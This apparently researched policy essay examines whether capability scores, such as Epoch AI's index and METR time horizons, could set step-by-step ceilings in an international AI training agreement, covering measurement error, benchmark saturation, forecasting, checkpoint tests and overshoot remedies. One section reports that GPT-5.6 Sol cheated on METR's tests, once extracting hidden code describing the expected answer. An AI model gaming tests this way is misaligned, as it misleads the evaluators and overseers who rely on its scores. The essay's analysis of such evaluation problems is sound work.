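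The choice of success rate can change how fast the time horizon appears to grow, as well as its length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human baseline. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If an agreement allowed one doubling per step, the two definitions would permit very different models.

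The assumed curve also strongly influences the result. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task will almost inevitably continue the established trend. This matters most for long tasks, of which METR has few.

A ceiling of "a 50% time horizon of twelve hours" would be much easier to explain to a parliament than a ceiling of 161 points, but a time horizon is harder to measure precisely enough. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which is a factor of 2.2 in each direction. If this model were the baseline and a step allowed a horizon 1.5 times as long, the ceiling would be 4 hours 3 minutes. If the range is a 95% interval, a one-sided guard band means dividing that ceiling by about 1.9. The new model's measured horizon could then be no more than about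 2 hours 7 minutes, a limit that the baseline model itself would exceed.

According to a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. This holds even for comparisons between two models, which have somewhat smaller errors than measurements of one model alone because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

The note also shows how much the result depends on the kind of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, although price ought to reflect working time. A figure such as "twelve hours" would therefore have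 to specify the kind of task.

### Do equal points mean equal risk?

If an agreement allows three points at every step, the steps may be equal only on the index itself. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

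On that conversion, a three-point step makes the horizon about 1.5 times as long. If the horizon starts at 8 hours, the first step adds about 4 hours. After five steps the horizon is 64 hours, and the sixth step adds another 33, about eight times as many as the first. Whether the sixth step is also eight times as dangerous depends on what a model could do with the extra hours.

A serious attack usually has several stages, and all of them have to succeed. Suppose an attack has ten, each behaves like a benchmark of difficulty 160 and slope 0.15, and the model's luck at one stage does not affect the next. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of success at one stage, raised to the tenth power:

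| Three-point step | Success at each stage | Success at all ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 158 to 161 | 43% to 54% | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| 176 to 179 | 92% to 95% | 42% to 57% |
| 190 to 193 | 98.9% to 99.3% | 90% to 93% |

The step from 176 to 179 adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. The step from 158 to 161 adds less than 0.2, yet it makes a much larger difference on an ordinary benchmark. The stages of a real attack differ in difficulty, and an attacker can retry some of them, which would make the danger appear at lower scores. The table still shows that a fixed permitted gain can be too small at one level and dangerously large at another.

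Risk also depends on things outside the model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability as a closer proxy for risk than compute, but still an indirect one, because it leaves out how people will use a system after release. The same score is also less dangerous if software companies have already fixed the weaknesses a model could exploit. Negotiators could therefore use the index to measure capability but set the size of each step separately, with smaller steps near abilities they consider dangerous. A uniform step would be simpler to negotiate, but the mathematics of the index doesn't justify one.

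### Separate limits for dangerous abilities

A single number can hide a large gain in one field. Ho and colleagues assume that one value of C describes a model, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests recognising places from photographs, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the programming advantage in most generations of Claude, although the shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking.

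For a rough idea of how a jump could disappear, imagine an index of 40 equally informative benchmarks, of which one is about hacking. A new model gains 15 points in hacking and 2 points in everything else. Its overall gain is about

(39 × 2 + 15) / 40 = 2.3 points,

which is within a three-point step. The actual index is a fitted curve rather than an average, but a lone benchmark has limited influence there too.

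The example is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so to measure hacking ability Epoch AI had to add 34 of them and build a separate Cyber ECI. On that scale, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If a month of progress adds about as many points on the cyber scale as on the general one, seven months is nearly nine points, or almost three of the steps in the example.

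Other measurements give similar results. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was also a very large leap on the Cyber ECI.

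People initially disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5, for reasons that matter to anyone writing a rule. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An agreement would therefore have to identify the exact version it limits. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out. Anthropic writes that when it released Mythos Preview, no public benchmark for exploits (programs that take advantage of a software weakness) was hard enough to measure it. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards and account for much of the lead that Epoch AI found.

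A cyber score also covers only part of hacking. Epoch AI's cyber benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. Epoch knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding new weaknesses in source code, and it could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them.

Another reason not to copy the Cyber ECI directly into an agreement is that Epoch AI scales its single-subject indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The indices can show that one model has jumped ahead of the others, but not that the whole field is improving faster in cybersecurity than in mathematics. If every developer made the same large gain in cybersecurity, the scaling would hide part of it. A cyber ceiling would therefore need its own fixed scale.

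METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the frontier, shows how separate limits for biology and AI research might be written. It has a general limit based on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and further limits for chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and AI research. A model must score below every limit, so a low score in one subject cannot make up for a high score in another. METR leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in, but it provides reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory procedures, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. For AI research, METR suggests programming tests or more demanding tests of machine-learning engineering.

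In METR's template, a company that reaches one of the figures has to start more intensive tests and protections. Parties to an agreement could instead use the same table as ceilings. They would also need a provision for specialised models, because a system trained on genetic sequences might score very low on a general index and still be dangerous. METR's template excludes models specially trained on biological data from its lighter rules for that reason. The AI Futures Project also raises the possibility of a narrower measure, like the ECI but focused on risky abilities such as automating AI research, and ideally including some private benchmarks.

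Each additional limit makes it more likely that an acceptable model fails by accident. If four tests each wrongly fail 5% of acceptable models, and their errors are independent, about 19% of acceptable models will fail at least one test. Giving developers wider margins would reduce this share but let more dangerous models through.

Some researchers have tried using a few scores as a compromise between one number and a long list. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extracts four scores from benchmark data: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (acting independently over many steps), and performance on older question-and-answer tests. The best models had passed every human group on the scientific axis, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence. However, four of the ten runs of the calculation reached a different solution, which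 moved some forecast dates by months or even years. None of the four axes corresponds to hacking or biological weapons, so a treaty would still need specific tests for those.

### How measures wear out

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The time horizon has reached that point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the test set grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Five of the tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a single success or failure changes a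 model's score on them by 20 percentage points.

Technical choices that once hardly mattered become important at this stage. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Under an agreement, a correction like that could make a model legal several months after it was found to exceed the limit.

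GPT-5.6 Sol produced a much larger discrepancy. When METR (2026) tested the model, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its usual harness, the software that gives a model its tools during a test. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

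| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At five index points per doubling, that is a difference of about 23 points, or more than seven of the three-point steps. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

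The standard rule counts cheating as failure, which makes some sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But the model may still be able to do it, so the rule can understate capability, which is the dangerous error when enforcing a ceiling. If the ceiling were 12 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it when METR counted cheating as failure and exceed it under both other treatments. An agreement would have to choose the treatment in advance, or require a new test whenever cheating could change the outcome.

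Mathematics benchmarks have stopped being useful just as fast. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it had been useful for about fourteen months.

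The corrected version came from an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, also had flawed problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose the most suspicious problems. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

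Faulty problems distort the index more as a benchmark nears saturation. Suppose 5% of the problems on a benchmark are impossible, so the highest attainable score is 95%. A model that scores 50% has solved 52.6% of the valid problems, and with a slope of 0.15 the difference equals 0.7 index points. A model that scores 90% has solved 94.7% of the valid problems, and the difference equals 4.6 points, more than the entire step in the example.

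Statisticians can correct for this if they know how many problems are faulty. Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, because about one problem in twenty is too vaguely described. On ExploitGym it uses 65%, since the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses can be exploited in the required way. These are reasonable guesses, and Epoch AI's results barely change with any ExploitGym maximum of 50% or more. But a developer whose model had just failed a gate would have a good reason to dispute the maximums.

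An index is less vulnerable to saturation than a single benchmark because its operators can add harder tests as models approach the top score on the old ones. To put old and new tests on the same scale, they need models that have taken both. For a time horizon, they also need people willing to spend days on each new task, which makes replacing tasks slow and expensive.

A halt gives test designers time to catch up, but it also leaves them without more capable models to try their hardest tests on. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The first model trained after a halt would be the first to do well on some of these tests. If testers rated a benchmark's difficulty at 165 when it was really 162, a model that got half the questions right would appear to have a capability score of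 165 on that benchmark. A model within the 161-point ceiling could then appear to exceed it, and the testers might discover the mistake only after several other models of similar ability had taken the test.

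## Can a model's score be known before it is trained?

The strongest objection to capability steps comes from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI would ideally limit capability directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it. By then "it might be too late", because a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, whereas it can calculate a run's FLOP before training.

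How much this matters depends on how well developers can forecast a score and whether they can stop a run that is about to exceed its ceiling. A developer that could forecast its next model's score to within half an index point would be in nearly as good a position as one that counts FLOP, but published forecasts are much less accurate than that.

### From compute to loss to test scores

Most forecasts go through a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer trains a series of small models, records their losses, and extends the curve to the size it wants to build. The usual equation is

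L = E + a/N^x + b/D^y,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the developer estimates a, b, x and y from the small runs. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the equation also gives the lowest loss that a FLOP budget can buy.

This part of the chain works fairly well if the developer tunes the small models thoroughly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. Accuracy depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how much each adjustment changes the parameters). They could not estimate the curve reliably when they tried 16 combinations of settings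 at each size, but they could estimate it accurately with 256. The curve held across about a factor of ten in scale, but further out, curves fitted to separate samples of runs gave very different values of E.

A factor of ten would be enough for most steps. But the agreement limits test scores rather than loss, and the link from loss to test scores is weaker. The 2026 experiments rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their designs differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. This relationship does not hold when the data changes, so developers who had spent a year of the halt cleaning and generating data could no longer rely on their old conversion from loss to scores.

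MIRI argues that scaling laws are of little use for forecasting the whole field today because they assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed. It thinks "some solid predictions" might be possible if a halt had stopped progress on both. A halt that stopped only large runs would make forecasting harder, because nobody would have tried the year's changes to algorithms and data at full size.

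Even with the data fixed, many tasks do not follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then jumped. Small changes to the method could also change the result. On one question-answering test, models trained on the RedPajama text collection looked better than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

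These were mostly small models tested on older benchmarks, so the 39% probably doesn't apply to a current index. The paper also acknowledges that better techniques may solve some of the prediction problems. But a developer can't assume that scores on a new benchmark will be predictable.

Schaeffer and colleagues offered one explanation in a 2024 paper for why test scores had remained so hard to forecast. They studied multiple-choice tests, on which a model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 30% to 40%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 25% to 45%, it gets the question wrong despite being better at predicting the correct answer. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which change much less regularly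 than that of the correct answer.

### How accurate forecasts have been

The best-known successful forecast of a model's score is OpenAI's for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and registered the forecast before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI also warned that some abilities were still hard to predict.

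OpenAI made that prediction under favourable conditions. It knew its own training recipe, kept it much the same across model sizes, and chose problems on which the small models had at least some success. GPT-4 also predates reasoning training.

Outsiders have to work from published scores. In a paper on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that models' results on different benchmarks largely rise and fall together, with one common factor explaining about 80% of the variation. They used such factors to predict results on harder tasks, including work by AI agents. The method is awkward for a treaty because someone must test models from a new family before placing that family on the scale.

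Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. Each method started from either training FLOP or release date. Some went straight from there to a benchmark score, while others first predicted the common factor or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers. The researchers fitted each method to older models and checked it against the best of the newer ones. These were the typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points:

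| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

For a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a score near 50%, an error of 8.2 percentage points equals about 2.2 index points, and one of 19.7 percentage points equals about 5.6. Averaging many benchmarks would cancel some of the error. But the forecasts covered only short periods, in some cases two months, and few frontier models were available to check them against.

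The two most accurate methods start from the model's release date. Release dates help predict scores because they are a proxy for everything that improves over time, including algorithms and spending. After a halt, dates would be nearly useless, since a year would have passed without any new frontier models. The best method that starts from FLOP has an error of 10.5 percentage points, or about 2.8 index points on the same benchmark.

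Errors can be much smaller when there are many similar runs to learn from. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, used more than 1,300 runs to predict the results of fine-tuning one model with 7 billion parameters. The typical error on 370 held-out runs was 1.47 percentage points, which would be about 0.4 index points on the benchmark above. But a frontier developer makes only a few runs at full scale, and each differs from the last. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or a large population of models with useful scores, and a developer trying a new design has neither.

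### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from RL, so a forecast that covers only pre-training is of limited use.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the pass rate during RL often follows an S-shaped curve:

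R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/H)^s).

R is the pass rate after H hours of computing, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate at which the model would eventually plateau. M is the number of hours needed to reach half of the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the run's progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the plateau varied by about 0.02.

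These results are useful to a developer that has settled on a recipe and is halfway through the run. They are less useful before the run, because the plateau depends on the recipe. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that would be about 2.4 index points, most of a three-point step. Some recipes that looked better in short runs also ended up worse in long ones. The researchers checked their predictions mainly on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the relationship to scores on other tests remained uncertain.

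Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and a second copy on mathematics and programming, then tried to predict the scores when each had used nearly twice as much compute. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the tests, but poor for some tests of programming and planning. They also fitted two kinds of curve, one that levels off and one that keeps rising, and both matched the early data almost perfectly. Scores then kept rising in the mathematics run and levelled off in the mixed run, and a developer could not have told from the early data which to expect.

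The same mathematics training moved two different base models in opposite directions on many unrelated tests. A developer might therefore forecast a model's general score quite well and still be wrong about its hacking or biology scores. This is a problem for the separate limits on dangerous abilities, because each would need its own forecast, without the averaging that makes the general index steadier.

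Choosing the right measure can make prediction a little easier. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two computer-game environments and found that Elo ratings were much more predictable than raw game scores. Forecasts stayed accurate over a hundredfold increase in compute, but results from games may not apply to language models.

### Aiming below the starting point

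In the earlier example, the best model before the halt scores 158 and the next ceiling is 161. Suppose a developer's forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and it wants no more than a 5% chance of exceeding the ceiling. It must then aim at

161 − 1.645 × 2 = 157.7,

which is below the model that already exists. The agreement permits a gain of three points, and a careful developer cannot plan for any gain at all.

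| Forecast error (standard deviation) | Highest score to aim for | Planned gain over 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 160.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 point | 159.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 points | 158.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 points | 157.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 points | 156.1 | −1.9 |

A developer that prepares well could plausibly forecast a model's score with an error of about two points. Suppose it trains three smaller models with the new recipe, using a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute, and fits a straight line to their scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale. If testers measure each score with a standard error of 1.5 points, the forecast for the full run has a standard error of 2.3 points, even if the true relationship is straight. Together, the three smaller runs use about 11% as much compute as the full run. Testing the small models with four times as many questions would roughly halve the forecast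 error, but it wouldn't correct the error that arises if the true relationship is curved.

The calculation so far compares the model's true score with the ceiling, but in practice the model also has to pass a test. The guard band for a measurement error of 1.5 points lowers the pass mark to 158.5. The developer's forecast error and the testers' measurement error have a combined standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the developer must aim for 154.4 to have a 95% chance of passing. The step would have to be about 6.6 points for the developer to aim as high as the old model's score, and 9.6 points for it to plan a gain of three. At 15 points a year, 9.6 points is nearly eight months of progress.

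A step that large undermines the reason for having steps. Negotiators would be adding room for error, but a developer who was lucky or willing to take a chance could use all 9.6 points.

A developer might accept a greater risk than 5%. If it aims at 160 with a forecast error of 2 points, it has about a 31% chance of ending above 161. Whether it would accept that risk depends on how serious the consequences of an overshoot would be, and on whether it can avoid one by stopping early.

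### Testing during the run

The best reply to MIRI's objection is that an agreement could require developers to test a model during training and stop the run if it reached the ceiling. They could run the tests on checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that developers routinely save during training. Developers would not need to forecast the final score accurately, as long as they could stop in time.

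The tests would have to come closer together as the model approached the ceiling. Doubling the compute adds about 3.2 points, using the average slope from Ho and colleagues and converting their scale at 15 index points a year. If a run would end at 161, tests at 158 and every half point after it would therefore fall when the run was about 52%, 58%, 65%, 72%, 80% and 90% complete. In a six-month run, the last checkpoint comes about 19 days before the end. That is long enough for automated tests, but studies that need human volunteers may take longer.

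This wrongly treats an unfinished model as if it were a smaller finished one. Developers usually lower the learning rate late in a run, which noticeably improves the model, and post-training comes later still. A raw checkpoint can therefore score well below what the same model would score if the developer finished it. To get a fair result, the developer would have to copy the checkpoint, finish the copy quickly, and test that. If finishing each copy took 5% of the run's compute, six tests would add 30% to the compute used. The agreement could reserve a fixed share of each run's compute for testing, so that developers had no reason to skimp on it.

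If measurement errors are independent, repeated testing will often stop a training run too early but rarely let it go much past the limit. Suppose each test has a standard error of 1.5 points, and inspectors stop the run the first time a measured score reaches 161. There is then about a two-in-three chance that they will stop it before the true score reaches 161, and a less than 2% chance that it will continue past a test taken when the true score is 162. But the errors probably won't be independent, because inspectors would give similar tests under similar conditions every time. If every test had exactly the same error, the chance of continuing past 162 would be 25%. Inspectors should therefore change the questions between checkpoints, and might confirm a high score with a second test before ending an expensive run.

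They could also use the early part of a run to forecast the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict what followed. Compared with assuming that the curve would stay flat, the best language models cut the error by about two thirds on loss curves and by 43% on RL rewards. Seeing the full curves of three related runs reduced one model's error on loss curves by a further 39%. An international inspectorate with every developer's training records might therefore forecast better than any single company could.

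These forecasts were of loss and reward, and nobody has shown that the method works equally well for capability tests. It also did badly on unusual runs. The best general-purpose monitor caught 41% of failing runs in advance, with one false alarm for every five healthy runs. A sudden rise in capability is different from a failed run, but there is no obvious reason to expect forecasters to predict it better.

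### Gains between and after checkpoints

Checkpoint tests protect against overshoot only if capability rises slowly between checkpoints. Researchers disagree about how often it jumps. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, while a test that gives partial credit shows steady progress. But Lourie and colleagues note that on some tasks the jump remains whatever the measure. A general index would smooth out a jump on a single benchmark, but a limit on hacking ability that relies on a few benchmarks might not, so inspectors would need to test dangerous abilities more often than general ones.

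Post-training needs closer monitoring than pre-training. DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during RL that, according to Khatri and colleagues, used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that is a gain of roughly 17 points in capability score. Testing at every half-point gain in mathematics would require about 34 checkpoints during this phase, whereas testing after every 10% of the run's FLOP would include at most one. Inspectors would do better to base the schedule on the model's progress, for example by requiring a test whenever its pass rate on a fixed set of problems rises by a given amount.

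A model can also gain capability after its last checkpoint without further training. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public result with the same model was 62.2%, from a team that had built more elaborate software around it. On the usual slope, the difference is about eight index points. If inspectors test with simple tools and customers later use better ones, a model can pass every checkpoint and still end up far above the ceiling. An agreement could ban customers from training the model themselves and require a new test after any further training, but it could hardly require one every time somebody wrote better software.

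Checkpoint testing therefore answers much of MIRI's objection for ordinary pre-training, where progress is slow enough to watch. The objection is still strong for RL and for improvements to tools. It also matters more when the ceiling is close to the dangerous level. A model that overshoots the ceiling by five points has broken the rules, but people can probably still control it if serious danger begins 30 points above the ceiling, whereas the same overshoot could be a disaster if danger begins three points above. MIRI doubts that anyone knows where the dangerous level is, which is a good reason to keep the first ceilings low.

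### What to do with a model that overshoots

Suppose the finished model scores 164 although the ceiling was 161. The simplest remedy is to destroy its parameters. This wastes most of the money the developer spent on the model, and inspectors can't easily be sure that no copy remains. The developer would also still know how to train the model, and could do so again in a later step or in secret.

Returning to the last checkpoint below the ceiling is much cheaper. With tests at half-point intervals, the developer might lose only a few weeks of training. This would work well if the model overshot because it was trained for too long. If a new post-training method caused the overshoot, applying it to the older checkpoint would push that checkpoint over the ceiling too. Inspectors would have to post-train the checkpoint and retest it before approving it.

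The parties could instead lock the model away until the ceiling had risen above its score. Developers would probably like this best, since they would eventually get to use what they had paid for. The serious drawbacks are that somebody could steal the model while it was stored, and that developers would have a reason to overshoot on purpose. A developer with a locked model at 167 would have its product for the third step ready before anyone had finished reviewing the first. The rule could reduce this advantage by making overshooting models wait one extra step and by forbidding their use to train or improve any other model.

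A developer might also offer to weaken the model by training it to forget certain knowledge or limiting how long it can work on a problem. This would be the least reliable remedy, because the ability may remain in the parameters, and someone who obtained them could remove the limits or restore the ability through training.

All of these remedies require inspectors to tell bad luck from cheating, which they can't do from outcomes alone. A developer that aims at 157.7 will overshoot about once in twenty runs, and one that aims at 160 about six times in twenty, but there may be too few frontier runs a year to tell them apart. Inspectors would learn more from the developer's plan. They could require it to register a forecast before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, along with the small runs behind it. A developer could then return to a checkpoint without a penalty if its forecast was honest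 and its small runs supported it, but could lose its permission to train if it had hidden a promising small run.

Every remedy also works only if the developer still controls the model. Models often run programs and use tools during RL, so a model that has passed the ceiling may already be acting before anyone tests it. From the start of the run, the developer would need security suited to a model some way above the ceiling.

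### What a compute limit leaves unknown

A developer can obey a FLOP limit without any of these difficulties, but the limit doesn't determine how capable the model will be.

The earlier rule lets developers double raw FLOP after a one-year halt. If algorithms became three times as efficient during that year, the same slope gives a gain of about 8 index points. If they became 60 times as efficient, the gain is about 22. A developer could therefore comply with the rule and produce a model that scores anywhere from 166 to 180. Under a ceiling of 161, inspectors would treat any of these scores as a serious violation. Developers are very unlikely to violate the compute limit by accident, but that is because the limit ignores gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are uncertain.

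MIRI describes its limit of 1e24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and the algorithms available before the agreement. To improve the odds, it sets the limit well below the compute used for current frontier models, and below the roughly 4e24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1. That margin makes sense for a long halt, but an agreement that lets developers go beyond the old frontier has to give it up.

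Another part of MIRI's plan would be more useful for resuming training in steps. Inspectors would allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If the first run after a halt followed the same rule and reused the developer's old data, doubling the compute should add about three points. The developer could forecast the score from its earlier models with much less error than for an untested recipe. It could then test improvements from the halt year in small runs and add them a few at a time. Developers would have to leave a year of better methods unused at first, and inspectors would have to read their code to confirm this.

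## How far can a test score fall below what a model can do?

A test score shows how well a model did under the test's conditions, and the same model may do much better under others. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and running time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they obtain and the best score the model could get.

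Poor elicitation nearly always lowers a score, unlike the random measurement error in the earlier examples, and asking more questions in the same way doesn't correct it. The gap between the score and what the model can do appears even without deliberate underperformance.

### Converting better prompts into compute

A model can score below its ability for several reasons. The prompt may not ask it to work step by step. The harness may lack a useful tool, such as a place to run code, or may handle the model's memory badly. Testers may allow one attempt where a real user could make fifty, or stop the model after an hour when it needs a day. They may also skip fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), when a little of it might have taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

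Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found a way to compare such different improvements. For each one, they asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same rise in score. If a model trained with compute C matches, after the improvement, an unimproved model trained with C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

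On one mathematics test, about 200 times more training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. A better method of checking the model's reasoning raised it by 8 points without the larger training run. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, getting those 8 points from training alone would take 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Prompting a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Teaching a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase on some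 tests. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose the best was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some methods made the model use 100 times more compute to run.

On the slope used earlier, where doubling the compute adds about 3.2 index points, a fivefold gain is worth about 7 points and a twentyfold gain about 14. A general index would usually rise by less, because many of these improvements help with only one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on published papers, where researchers may have chosen benchmarks that flattered their methods. A very large estimated gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test.

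METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents. The model succeeded on 5% of them after pre-training alone. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version succeeded on 30% with much the same simple harness. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that chose among eight actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, OpenAI's post-training would add about 14 index points and METR's improvements about 2.4. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of harness can also lower the score.

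METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this sort of work. If that were generally true, testers could wait until post-training was complete and add a margin of a few points to the score, but newer results give less reason to think so.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on which levels a player completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

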